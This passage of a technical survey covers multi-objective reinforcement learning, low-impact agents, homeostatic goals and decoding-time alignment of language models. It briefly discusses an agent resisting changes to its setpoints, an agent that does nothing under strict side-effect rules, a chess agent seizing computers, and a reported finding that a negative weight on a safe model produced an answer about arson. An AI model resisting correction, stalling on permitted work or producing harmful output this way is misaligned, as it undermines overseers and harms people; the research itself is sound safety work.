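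Every method trained for at most 30,000 steps, in five runs. Average utility is measured by drawing many sets of weights, finding the learned policy that scores highest under each set, and averaging those scores. This directly tests how well the policies would serve a person whose weights were unknown during training. The fairness score, Sen welfare, multiplies the total benefit by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. All scores are normalised, and higher is better.

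| City and method | Average utility, 2 groups | 4 groups | 10 groups | Fairness score, 2 groups | 4 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an, GPI-LS | 0.27 | 0.33 | – | 0.21 | 0.23 | – |
| Xi'an, PCN | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Xi'an, LCN | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Xi'an, LCN-Redist | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Xi'an, LCN-Mean | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
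| Amsterdam, GPI-LS | 0.30 | 0.92 | – | 0.16 | 0.47 | – |
| Amsterdam, PCN | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Amsterdam, LCN | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Amsterdam, LCN-Redist | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Amsterdam, LCN-Mean | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

PCN usually had higher average utility than LCN with up to seven groups, but LCN was ahead in both cities with eight or more. Michailidis and colleagues explain that, as groups are added, the number of Pareto-optimal results grows so fast that PCN has too many different examples to imitate. In Xi'an, PCN ended with fewer than ten policies when there were up to three groups and more than sixty when there were ten, while LCN always ended with fewer than ten policies. LCN also had the higher fairness score in every setting.

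With ten groups, no version did well on both measures. LCN-Redist did best for arbitrary weights, while LCN and LCN-Mean were fairer. A designer who picks a version before training therefore narrows the trade-offs that a person can choose later. The comparison with GPI-LS is weak because it ran for only 30,000 steps, while its original tests on larger problems ran for over 200,000. It still had the highest average utility of all the methods in Amsterdam with four groups.

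### Rules other than weighted sums

The guarantee for a library of policies can fail under a non-linear rule. Suppose the robot's first step always yields (4, 0), and its second yields either (0, 4) or (3, 3). One stored policy chooses (0, 4) and ends with (4, 4), a maximin utility of 4. Another chooses (3, 3) and ends with (7, 3), a utility of 3. If the robot applies maximin to the stored vectors at the second step, it compares 0 with 3 and chooses (3, 3), so it ends with a utility of 3 when the first policy would have given it 4. Adding past rewards to the stored vectors before applying maximin fixes this case, but not the problems with averages that arise in Space Traders.

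Mertens and colleagues point out that successor features can handle one kind of non-linear rule, the kind that applies to each step separately before the steps are added up. In their example of a car that hits things, the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light bumps don't add up to one heavy crash. A designer can compute the injury risk at each step and add it as an extra feature. The owner can later change how much this feature counts, but not the curve that relates force to injury, because the agent learned its totals with that curve.

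The agent can get around this limit by using one feature for every state, though this takes much more computation. Any reward that depends on the state is then a weighted sum of the features, so the owner can change the curve too. In general, the owner still cannot apply rules about the total for an episode or the average over many episodes, because ordinary successor features allow only weighted sums once the rewards have been added up.

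For SER, a complete Pareto set avoids the restriction if the user wants a deterministic policy. The set lists each candidate policy's average result, so the user can apply any utility function at the start and follow the policy that scores highest. *gTLO* also avoids the restriction for one family of rules, because its network takes the threshold as an input. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) presents an algorithm that optimises general objectives, not just weighted sums, without retraining for each one.

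## Low-impact and resource tasks: thresholds against smooth loss aversion

An owner can reweight an objective after training only if the agent has learned about it, and designers often leave objectives out. A robot that learned only about parcels and battery charge can't estimate how many vases it will knock over, so no choice of weights will make it careful with vases.

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a second objective that covers side effects in general. The idea comes from a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, who observed that disturbances to the environment are usually bad unless the task requires them. A penalty for any disturbance may therefore prevent accidents that nobody thought of. Vamplew and colleagues cite Omohundro's example of an agent whose only goal is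 to win at chess, which might take over other computers to play slightly better if it could act outside the game.

Earlier low-impact agents typically combined the task reward with the side-effect penalty in a weighted sum, as Smith and colleagues noted in their 2021 essay. Vamplew and colleagues kept the two rewards separate and tested several rules based on lexicographic ordering. The best performer was a form of TLO that ranks side effects first, with a threshold, and the task reward second.

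The agent computes the side-effect reward from its observations, so nobody has to write a penalty for each kind of damage. The reward for a step is the change in a quantity called a potential. Without discounting, this is

$$r^A_{t+1} = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is 0 while the environment is as the agent found it and −1 while a door is open. Opening the door then gives a reward of −1, and closing it again gives +1. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, as they did for rewards based on changes in utility, so the agent is penalized only for the condition in which it leaves the environment. The running total of this reward also depends only on the starting state and the current one, so the agent doesn't have to store it separately.

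### Bottles, boxes and doors

The researchers evaluate the agents with a performance score, $R^*$, that the agents never receive. It equals the task reward minus penalties for lasting damage, so an agent that maximizes only its task reward can earn a high reward and still score poorly on $R^*$.

In the Doors environment, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and 50 for reaching the goal. A corridor leads to the goal in 10 steps. A more direct route goes through two doors and takes 6 steps if the agent leaves them open, or 8 if it closes them behind it. $R^*$ deducts 10 for each open door.

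In the Sokoban task, named after the box-pushing puzzle game, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or use more moves to push it sideways, which the agent can undo. $R^*$ deducts 25 for each wall the box touches at the end.

In two further worlds, the agent carries bottles along a row of five squares. It earns 25 for each of two deliveries and loses 1 per step. It can carry both bottles at once, but if it does, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of the three middle squares. $R^*$ deducts 50 for each bottle left on the ground. In Unbreakable Bottles, the agent can pick a dropped bottle up again, so carrying two is sensible. In Breakable Bottles it can't, so it should make two trips.

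*Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) reused all four worlds. Each agent was trained for 5,000 episodes, and every experiment was repeated 100 times. One of the agents adds the two Q-values. After training, it scored −4 in Sokoban, while TLO scored 40. The −4 is consistent with a quick trip worth 46, minus a penalty of 50 for leaving the box in a corner, touching two walls. TLO also scored higher in Doors (43 to 25) and Breakable Bottles (36 to 27.4). In Unbreakable Bottles, where the agent can undo the damage, the two scored almost the same, at 43.6 and 43.7.

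### How a threshold can stop an agent

TLO reached these results slowly in Breakable Bottles. Suppose that an agent, while exploring, picks up two bottles. It has to cross three squares, so the chance that it drops one is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$$

Every way of finishing the task now has an average side effect of about −0.27. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is −0.2. None of them meets it, but standing still does, because the bottle can't fall if it doesn't move. The agent loses 1 for every step it waits, but it still waits because TLO puts side effects first.

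In some runs, TLO's task reward stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up with that of the smoother method only around episode 4,000. The agent recovered because it explored less over time and so stopped picking up the second bottle. The stall therefore slowed learning without harming the final policy. It would be more serious for a robot that has to learn while deployed, or one that can end up in such a state regardless of its own actions.

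More objectives make this kind of paralysis more likely. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, considers a strict maximin agent that has dozens of objectives and can choose to do nothing. Almost every action makes something slightly worse, so the agent usually does nothing. If an action has an independent 10% chance of harming each of 30 objectives, it has only about a 4% chance of harming none of them. The team later suggested that the agent could ask a person for help when its cautious rule vetoes an action that a plain sum would choose and the agent has no other usable plan.

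### Smooth loss aversion

Smith and colleagues wanted a rule that protects the worst objective without a cutoff. They apply a concave function $f$ to each component of the vector Q-value and add the results:

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_i f(v_i)$$

A concave function flattens as its input rises, so a unit matters more to an objective that is doing badly than to one that is doing well. This makes the sum a form of soft maximin. Their main candidate is SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion:

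$$f_{\text{SFELLA}}(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & x \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

SFELLA counts a loss of 1 as −1.72 and a loss of 3 as −19.1, while it counts a gain of 1 as 0.69 and a gain of 50 as 3.93. It treats all objectives alike and gives priority to whichever falls furthest below zero, so nobody has to decide in advance which one is the safety objective.

It builds on MORE (multi-objective reward exponential), an earlier rule by Rolf:

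$$f_{\text{MORE}}(x) = -e^{-x}$$

ELA, or exponential loss aversion, adds 1 so that zero stays at zero:

$$f_{\text{ELA}}(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$$

The added constant is the same for every action, so MORE and ELA lead to the same choices. Both have a ceiling, unlike SFELLA, whose logarithm keeps rising. Under ELA, no gain on an objective can be worth more than 1.

SEBA (squared error based alignment) does distinguish between objectives. It leaves the task reward as it is and squares the side effects:

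$$f_{\text{SEBA}}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{for the task} \\ -x^2 & \text{for side effects, with } x \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

In Doors, the agent gets −1 for each step before the last and +50 for the last, so the corridor is worth 50 − 9 = 41. The table compares the three routes, again with a TLO threshold of −0.2.

| Route | Vector (task, side effects) | Weighted sum | TLO: clipped side effects, then task | SFELLA |
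|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | (41, 0) | 41 | −0.2, then 41 | 3.74 |
| Doors left open | (45, −1) | 44 (1st) | −1, then 45 | 2.11 |
| Doors closed | (43, 0) | 43 | −0.2, then 43 (1st) | 3.78 (1st) |

SFELLA scores the open doors at ln 46 − 1.72 = 2.11. The two steps saved add only ln 46 − ln 44, or about 0.04, far less than the 1.72 subtracted for the side effect. TLO leads to the same choice by ruling the open doors out.

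SFELLA also avoids the stall with the two bottles. If the agent waits for ten steps and delivers nothing, its task reward is −10, which SFELLA converts to $1 - e^{10}$, or about −22,000. The agent therefore strongly prefers to risk a bottle. Such a large penalty is a reason for caution, though, because SFELLA was designed for values mostly between −3 and 3, and the rewards in these worlds go far outside that range.

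### Results during and after training

TLO already ended with excellent policies, so the comparison is based on how well the agents did while they were learning. This matters for agents that learn in the real world, where mistakes during training, such as breaking a bottle, do real damage. The table shows the average $R^*$ over the 5,000 training episodes.

| World | Weighted sum | TLO | SFELLA | ELA | SEBA |
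|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 | 4.08 | 1.43 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 | 16.35 | 28.71 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 | −9.33 | −0.48 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 | 5.28 | −14.98 |

SFELLA did better than TLO in three worlds, clearly in Breakable Bottles and narrowly in the other two. After training, the two performed equally well in those worlds. SFELLA failed in Sokoban, with a final average of 4.36 against TLO's 40. If every run ended at either −4 or 40, only about a fifth of SFELLA's runs found the safe solution. Smith and colleagues suggest that in Sokoban it may be especially important to control side effects before pursuing the task. When they multiplied the side-effect reward by ten, SFELLA also reached 40, so its failure depends on the scale of the rewards.

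SEBA performs poorly because it is designed for side-effect rewards that are never positive, but in these worlds an agent earns +1 for undoing damage. SEBA's squared penalty turns that +1 into −1, so it penalizes the agent as much for closing a door as for opening it.

SFELLA has a milder version of this problem, because the team left accumulated rewards out of the state in these four worlds after finding that including them brought no improvement. The omission does less harm here than in the fairness task because, with a potential-based reward, the state already shows what damage the agent has done. But the agent applies SFELLA only to future rewards, so a repair counts as a gain. Closing a door is then worth ln 2, or 0.69, although opening it scored −1.72. If the agent applied SFELLA to the total for the whole episode, closing the door would bring that total from −1 back to 0 and be worth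 the full 1.72.

### Changing the scale of the rewards

The researchers repeated each experiment with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. They had predicted that a smooth function would perform better than TLO in these tests, especially when the side-effect reward was rescaled, because TLO's threshold fits only one scale.

The Doors example shows why this was plausible and where it fails. If side effects shrink to a tenth, leaving the doors open has a side effect of −0.1, which meets TLO's threshold, so TLO leaves them open. SFELLA scores leaving them open at 3.72 and closing them at 3.78, so it still closes them. If side effects shrink to a hundredth, leaving the doors open scores 3.82, and SFELLA leaves them open too. The trained agents did the same. At a tenth, SFELLA ended with 43 and TLO with 25, and at a hundredth both ended with 25.

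The prediction failed across the four worlds. Of the 16 settings with a rescaled side-effect reward, the team counted 5 in which SFELLA did better than TLO during learning and 2 in which it did worse, although their results table marks 6 significant wins. They found no clear difference in the rest and concluded that rescaling was not where SFELLA had its main advantage.

With a rescaled task reward, SFELLA did better than TLO during learning in 10 of 16 settings and worse in 5, three of them in Sokoban. The logarithm accounts for much of SFELLA's stability across reward scales, because multiplying a large task reward by 100 adds about 4.6 to the score of every successful route and barely changes the differences between them. TLO's final policies were even more stable, performing equally well at every scale in all four worlds, because TLO uses the task reward only to rank actions that tie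 on side effects, and multiplying the reward doesn't change that ranking.

The agents in these experiments may not have needed a non-linear rule. When the side-effect reward was 100 times larger, the weighted sum ended with scores of 36 in Breakable Bottles, 43 in Doors, 40 in Sokoban and 43.6 in Unbreakable Bottles, which match or nearly match the best any agent achieved. During learning, it also did slightly better in three worlds, and much better in Breakable Bottles, than TLO had at the original scale.

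This is unsurprising because $R^*$ is itself roughly a weighted sum. Smith and colleagues describe it as an arbitrary combination in which one unit of side effects offsets 10 to 50 units of task reward, depending on the world. An agent with similar weights optimizes $R^*$ almost directly, and a designer could build the same weights into a composite reward. But a designer who doesn't know how heavily damage should count against task reward doesn't know which weights to choose. SFELLA found the right policy in three of the four worlds without any weights, while TLO found it in all four but used thresholds that its developers had tuned.

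SFELLA's advantage also depended on applying the function to the Q-values. When the team transformed each reward instead, SFELLA lost its lead in Breakable Bottles and fell far behind TLO in Doors. In Doors, this change increased each step penalty from 1 to 1.72 and reduced the goal reward from 50 to 3.9.

### Making the smooth function coarse

To find out whether smoothness was what helped SFELLA, the team rounded one objective at a time before applying the function:

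$$x' = s \cdot \text{round}(x/s)$$

They varied the step size $s$ from 0.01 to 100 and expected SFELLA to get worse as the steps grew, until it resembled a rule with a threshold. SFELLA did get worse in Breakable Bottles. It averaged 6.61 during learning when side effects were rounded to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 with steps of 1, and 1.39 with steps of 100, which was below TLO's 1.82.

The largest steps are a poor test of smoothness because all the rewards in these worlds round to 0 at a step size of 100, so the agent gets no signal from one objective. When that objective was the task, its average in Breakable Bottles fell to −40.

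The results with steps of 1 are more informative. Carrying two bottles has an average side effect of about −0.27, which rounds to 0, so an agent with steps of 1 ignores the risk. In Doors, the side effects of each route are whole numbers, and this rounding did no harm. In Unbreakable Bottles, where dropping a bottle hardly matters, it even helped a little. So SFELLA seems to benefit from responding to small average risks, though whether this is an advantage depends on how much those risks matter. Smith and colleagues add that they didn't tune the position of the steps, whereas TLO's developers had tuned its threshold, and that tuning might have recovered some of the lost performance.

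### Food, drink and gold

In the low-impact worlds, a task conflicts with a constraint. In a later version of the study, the team turned to tasks that never end and in which the agent needs several resources at once. The first was a world Rolf had used to test MORE, which has three tiles in a row, with food at one end and drink at the other. Each step on the food tile brings 0.1 food but uses up 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink tile brings 0.02 drink but uses up 0.018 food. Each step on the middle tile uses up 0.001 of each.

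An agent that adds up the rewards stays on one tile to avoid the cost of crossing. To keep both supplies from falling, an agent needs between 4.5 and about 5.6 steps of drinking for every step of eating, ignoring the small cost of the middle tile. SFELLA and MORE both learned this balance, each spending about 5.3 steps on the drink tile for every step on the food tile over the last 5,000 of 20,000 steps. SFELLA collected slightly more food, equal to only a few extra steps of eating. The state of these agents included a record of past rewards, in which older rewards counted for less.

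The team then added a gold tile. Stepping on it uses up food and drink, but gold, once collected, never runs down. They expected SFELLA to collect more gold than MORE because SFELLA has no ceiling on gains. With gold worth 0.1 per step, SFELLA collected more food than MORE but no more gold.

The team then repeatedly doubled the value of gold, up to 1.6, with 10 runs at each value. At values of 0.2 and above, SFELLA collected more gold than MORE. At 1.6, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile, compared with 40 for MORE, which works out to about 413 units of gold against 64.

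The gap arises because MORE's utility has a ceiling. If an agent already has 5 units of gold, one more adds about 0.004 to its utility under MORE and 0.15 under SFELLA. The MORE agent visited the gold tile most often when gold was worth between 0.2 and 0.4. It visited less often at higher values because a few visits were enough to bring its utility close to the ceiling. The SFELLA agent's visits kept increasing with the value of gold, though they had almost levelled off by 1.6.

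At the highest value of gold, SFELLA collected nearly 100 units of gold but lost about 2 units of food and drink over 1,000 steps. The team considers this a small loss for that much gold, but it is not obviously small if food and drink stand for an animal's needs. The agent's record of past rewards fades by 1% per step, so it mainly covers the last hundred steps. A steady loss of 2 units per 1,000 steps appears in that record as about −0.2, which SFELLA scores at −0.22. The agent could therefore keep running down its supplies throughout its life without ever receiving a large penalty.

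### Homeostatic objectives

Food and drink differ from gold in another way that none of these functions captures. Under SFELLA more food is always better, if only slightly, but an animal can eat too much. Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, therefore propose that many objectives should have a target, or setpoint, as each need did in the homeostasis experiments by Dulberg and colleagues. A simple version is

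$$u(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

where $x_i^*$ is the setpoint of objective $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. This extends the idea behind SEBA, which already allowed a side effect to be a distance from some target, such as the right temperature.

Suppose the setpoints for food and drink are both 10 and the weights are 1.

| Food and drink | Sum | SFELLA | Squared distance from setpoints, negated |
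|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) | 20 | 3.04 | −200 |
| (8, 8) | 16 | 4.39 | −8 (1st) |
| (15, 15) | 30 (1st) | 5.55 (1st) | −50 |

SFELLA and the squared distance both give a poor score to a double ration of food with nothing to drink. SFELLA scores (15, 15) highest, while the homeostatic rule scores it below a small shortage. Pihlakas and Three Laws keep concave functions for goals such as gold and money, where extra units lose value but don't become harmful.

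They argue that a homeostatic agent is safer because, unlike a maximising agent, it has a point at which it can stop. If its goal is to have 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and then stops, provided its other objectives are also near their targets. They also expect a homeostatic agent to accept correction more easily. Its designers would build it on the assumption that setpoints can change, so it would have little reason to plan far ahead or to prevent people from giving it new targets.

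The argument about correction is weaker than the one about stopping. An agent that judges the future by its current setpoints still expects a loss if someone moves them, and it could avoid that loss by resisting the change. The squared penalty doesn't remove this incentive, so the agent's acceptance of correction has to come from the further assumption about changing setpoints. Pihlakas and Three Laws acknowledge that researchers still have to work out and test the details. They also note that a bounded goal can lead to unbounded effort. An agent with a very strong safety objective might spend enormous resources checking that it has done no harm, so they call for diminishing returns for safety as well.

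A related problem arises when the agent can't satisfy an objective. The essay compares such an objective to a negative utility monster, because it is always the furthest from its target and so takes up all the agent's attention. With squared distances, this happens only if the agent can make some progress on it. If a variable is 15 units off target and an action can reduce the distance by just 0.1, the penalty falls by almost 3, which is more than the agent would gain by fully correcting another variable that is 1 unit off. The agent will then neglect objectives it could meet. The essay proposes triage, which means giving up some objectives, but it doesn't provide a rule for choosing them.

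Timing is another open problem. An agent that tried to keep food and drink perfectly balanced at every moment would constantly move between them. The resource tasks hinted at this problem. In the world with gold, MORE spent more time than SFELLA on the tile that provides nothing, which the team attributed to MORE's stricter demand for balance at each step. Pihlakas and Three Laws think the agent has to work out for itself how long it can attend to one need while neglecting another. Some needs also return. A person may have had enough novelty today but want more tomorrow, so a setpoint for a single moment doesn't capture the goal.

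### Language models on balancing tasks

The essay is an argument about design, supported by analogies with biology and control engineering and by Pihlakas's experience with worker-scheduling software. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) turned the same ideas into tests for large language models. People often assume that these models are safer than reinforcement learning agents because they predict text and don't pursue a goal persistently.

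In the tests, a model has to control a simple environment over many steps, with observations in a simplified format. One task is to keep a single variable near a target, and another is to do the same for several variables. These tasks correspond to the homeostatic needs in the essay. A third kind of task has no targets and requires the model to balance objectives that can grow without limit, which correspond to the essay's goods with diminishing returns.

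The researchers report systematic failures like those of a runaway optimiser, an agent that keeps increasing one quantity at the expense of everything else. In a forum post about the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that an assistant might count it as a success to feed someone more and more, or to make them excessively happy, while the person suffers from the excess.

The failures don't show that the models have an unbounded goal. The team has noted that its results and another study of language models as decision-makers both show a "frequency bias", a tendency to repeat whichever action already appears most often in the context. If that action is eating, the model will look greedy even if it assigns no value to food. In the homeostasis tasks, the simulation also adds occasional deviations of its own, so the model isn't always the cause when a variable strays from its target.

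The tests also don't compare ways of combining objectives, because a language model in these environments has no vector Q-values to apply SFELLA or a threshold to. The results suggest that its training and instructions alone are not enough to make it balance several needs reliably over a long run.

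## Language models: combining objectives while generating text

A language model has no vector Q-values of its own, but researchers can add a separate estimate for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and combine the estimates as the model generates text.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To make the model a better assistant, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these preferences, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model receives the reward when the answer is complete. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so even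 a non-linear rule for combining rewards doesn't need an augmented state.

Developers can train a language model on a sum of scores from several reward models, using fixed weights. Researchers call this multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF). Every new set of weights requires another training run. The alternative is inference-time alignment, which *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes as selecting or steering a model's answers without updating its parameters.

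### Mixing models trained for single objectives

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start with one trained model per objective and mix their predictions at every token. Their method is called multi-objective decoding (MOD). It relies on a penalty that developers already use in training. A model that maximises its reward without restraint tends to exploit errors in the reward model, so developers penalise it for moving away from its starting version, the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, training on objective $i$ maximises

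$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R_i(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the trained model gives. It is zero if the two models are identical. The best model for this goal has a simple form:

$$\pi_i(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(R_i(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training multiplies the base probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Now suppose the user wants the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i R_i$, with weights that add up to 1. The best model for this reward is a product of the models for the single objectives:

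$$\pi_w(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i R_i/\beta\Big) = \prod_i \Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp(R_i/\beta)\Big]^{w_i} \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

The logarithm of this formula is a weighted sum of the models' log-probabilities. The reward models and the base model no longer appear in it, so the user needs only the trained models and the weights. MOD applies the formula one token at a time and chooses the token with the highest score.

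Suppose someone asks how to remove a wasps' nest, and a helpful model and a harmless model each assign probabilities to three possible first tokens. The probabilities are made up for this example.

| Next token | Helpful model | Harmless model | Plain average | MOD, equal weights | MOD, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
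| "First" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

"First" scores $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.25} = 0.25$ under equal weights, while each of the others scores $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.05} \approx 0.19$. The table shows these scores rescaled to add up to 1. A low probability from either model sharply lowers a token's score, so MOD chooses "First", which has a moderate probability under both models, whereas averaging the probabilities would rank it last.

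The penalty also preserves information that the mixture needs. Shi and colleagues consider a task with four possible answers. The first has rewards of (1, −1) and the second (−1, 1). Of the remaining two, one has (0.5, 0.5) and the other (0, 0). Without a penalty, each model always gives the answer with the highest reward for its objective, so the two models provide no way to tell which of the last two is the good compromise. The arbitrator between parcels and letters had the same problem with Mill Road when the learners only recommended actions. With the penalty, each model keeps some probability on every answer the base model might give, and more on the better ones.

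### Mixing predictions or averaging parameters

Another method, rewarded soups, also starts with one model per objective, but averages their parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i$$

The result is a single model, so it takes no more computation to run than any one of the originals. The original models must have the same architecture and starting point, whereas MOD requires only that they divide text into the same tokens.

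Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on models with 7 billion parameters. In a summarisation task with rewards for quality and faithfulness, MOD generally achieved better trade-offs than rewarded soups and MORLHF. In a test with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, it beat rewarded soups on every pair, and with equal weights on all three, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. MORLHF balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD, but it needed a separate training run for each set of weights.

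A further test mixed models of different sizes, which parameter averaging can't do. It used a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in coding and two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general answer quality. The weights below are in that order.

| Model or mixture | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxic output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 41.68 | 5 |
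| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| Weights 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.74 | 48.5 | 21.95 | 0.01 |
| Weights 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 52.96 | 44 | 45.12 | 0.58 |

The second mixture beat the coding model on all four measures. But weighting the three models equally gave a worse coding score than any of them alone. A mixture's score doesn't always fall between the scores of the models it combines, so the user may have to try several weightings.

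Averaging parameters has no guarantee like the one for mixing answer probabilities. Shi and colleagues prove that under the KL penalty, the best model for a weighted reward need not be among the averages of the single-objective models. They give the example of a language model's attention layers, which multiply two matrices together, so reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Averaging a model with a copy altered in this way sets both matrices to zero, and the layer stops working even though the two models behaved identically. Models that share a starting point are unlikely to differ so drastically, which may be why averaging often works in practice.

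Weights can also be negative, which creates a risk. In a safety test, Shi and colleagues gave the helpful model a weight of 5 and the safe model a weight of −4. The helpful model alone had a harmlessness score of −8.26, while the mixture scored −14.88 and gave a dangerous answer to a question about arson. Rewarded soups with the same weights only repeated one word. Someone who has both models can therefore use the safe one to produce harmful text without training an unsafe model.

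### Good tokens and good answers

The product formula is exact for whole answers, but MOD applies it to single tokens. Suppose an answer can start with token A or token B. B completes the answer, and A is followed by one more token, either 1 or 2. The helpful model and the harmless model both give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. After A, the helpful model gives 1 a probability of 0.99, and the harmless model gives 2 a probability of 0.99.

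With equal weights, MOD starts with A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. It then chooses between two endings, each likely under only one model. The whole answer A1 has a probability of 0.594 under one model and 0.006 under the other, so its score is $\sqrt{0.594 \times 0.006} \approx 0.06$. A2 has the same score. B has the highest score, 0.4, but MOD never writes it.

Each model gives A a high probability based on that same model also choosing the next token. This is the "illusion of control" that Russell and Zimdars described in separate Q-learners. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce performance, but they don't measure how often it does.

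### Guidance from smaller models

Tuning a large model for every objective takes a lot of computation. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small value model for each objective. Given unfinished text, each value model estimates the reward the finished answer will get. Together, these estimates are close to the vector Q-value of earlier sections, though training can also include a KL penalty.

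At each step, MAVIS takes the $k$ tokens that the base model considers most likely, asks every value model to score the text with each of them added, and adjusts the probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{m} \lambda_m Q_m(s,a)\Big)$$

Here $\lambda_m$ is the user's weight on objective $m$, and a smaller $\eta$ gives the value models more influence. With $\eta = 1$, if two tokens are equally likely under the base model and have weighted values of 3 and 2, the first becomes $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the second.

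To train a value model, the researchers generate answers that branch at random points. They assign each finished answer its reward and each branching point the average reward of the answers that continue from it. Values learned from the base model's own answers can be too low, because an unusual opening may lead to an excellent answer that the base model would rarely complete. The researchers therefore generate new answers with the guided model and train again, for up to four rounds per objective in total. After the first round, each value model learns from text that it alone has guided, so adding the values during generation again assumes that every objective will control the rest of the answer.

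Carleton and colleagues tested MAVIS on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, guided by value models based on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. They report better trade-offs than MOD and rewarded soups, and results that match or exceed MORLHF's. However, they kept training until MAVIS had a higher average reward on the test prompts than the baselines, at a similar or lower KL divergence. This stopping rule favours MAVIS in the comparison.

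A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, also judged answers to 100 prompts with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. With the 7B model, MAVIS won 56.5% of comparisons against MOD and 67.5% against rewarded soups, but only 35.5% against MOODPO, a model trained to read the weights from its prompt. With the 13B model, MAVIS won 62% against MOODPO. MOODPO responded much less reliably than MAVIS when users changed the weights.

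In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single guiding model that takes the objectives' weights as an input, like the networks for all weights described earlier. They draw random weights, compute a loss for each objective from pairs of answers, and minimise the weighted sum of the losses. The weights control only a small matrix inside each adapted layer, with 16 entries in their experiments. To generate text, they multiply the base model's probability for each token by the guiding model's probability raised to a power that sets the guiding model's influence.

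PARM learns from whole answers under each set of weights, so it can in principle learn which openings lead to good compromises. An earlier method, GenARM, trains one guiding model per objective and adds their log-probabilities. The table compares hypervolumes, where higher is better. In the last two rows, MOD refers to a variant in which small tuned models steer a larger one.

| Base model and guide | Objectives | Rewarded soups | MOD | GenARM | PARM |
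|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B guided by 7B | 2 | 69.79 | 89.96 | 99.34 | 113.38 |
| 65B guided by 7B | 2 | – | 96.57 | 114.76 | 121.73 |
| 7B guided by 1.1B | 3 | – | 42.92 | 44.38 | 82.12 |

Lin and colleagues also measured how closely the rewards followed the requested weights. In the first test, PARM scored 2.59, MOD 2.15 and GenARM 0.80. They attribute GenARM's low score to separate training, but MOD also uses separately trained models and scored much higher, so separate training can't be the whole explanation.

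Carleton and colleagues then compared MAVIS with PARM. Although MAVIS trains its value models separately, it achieved a 36% higher helpfulness reward and a 22% higher harmlessness reward when all the weight was on the objective being measured. Joint training may still help, but better value estimates seem to have mattered more in this comparison. Separate value models also make it easier to add an objective, since PARM has to be retrained from scratch each time.

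### Putting the worst objective first

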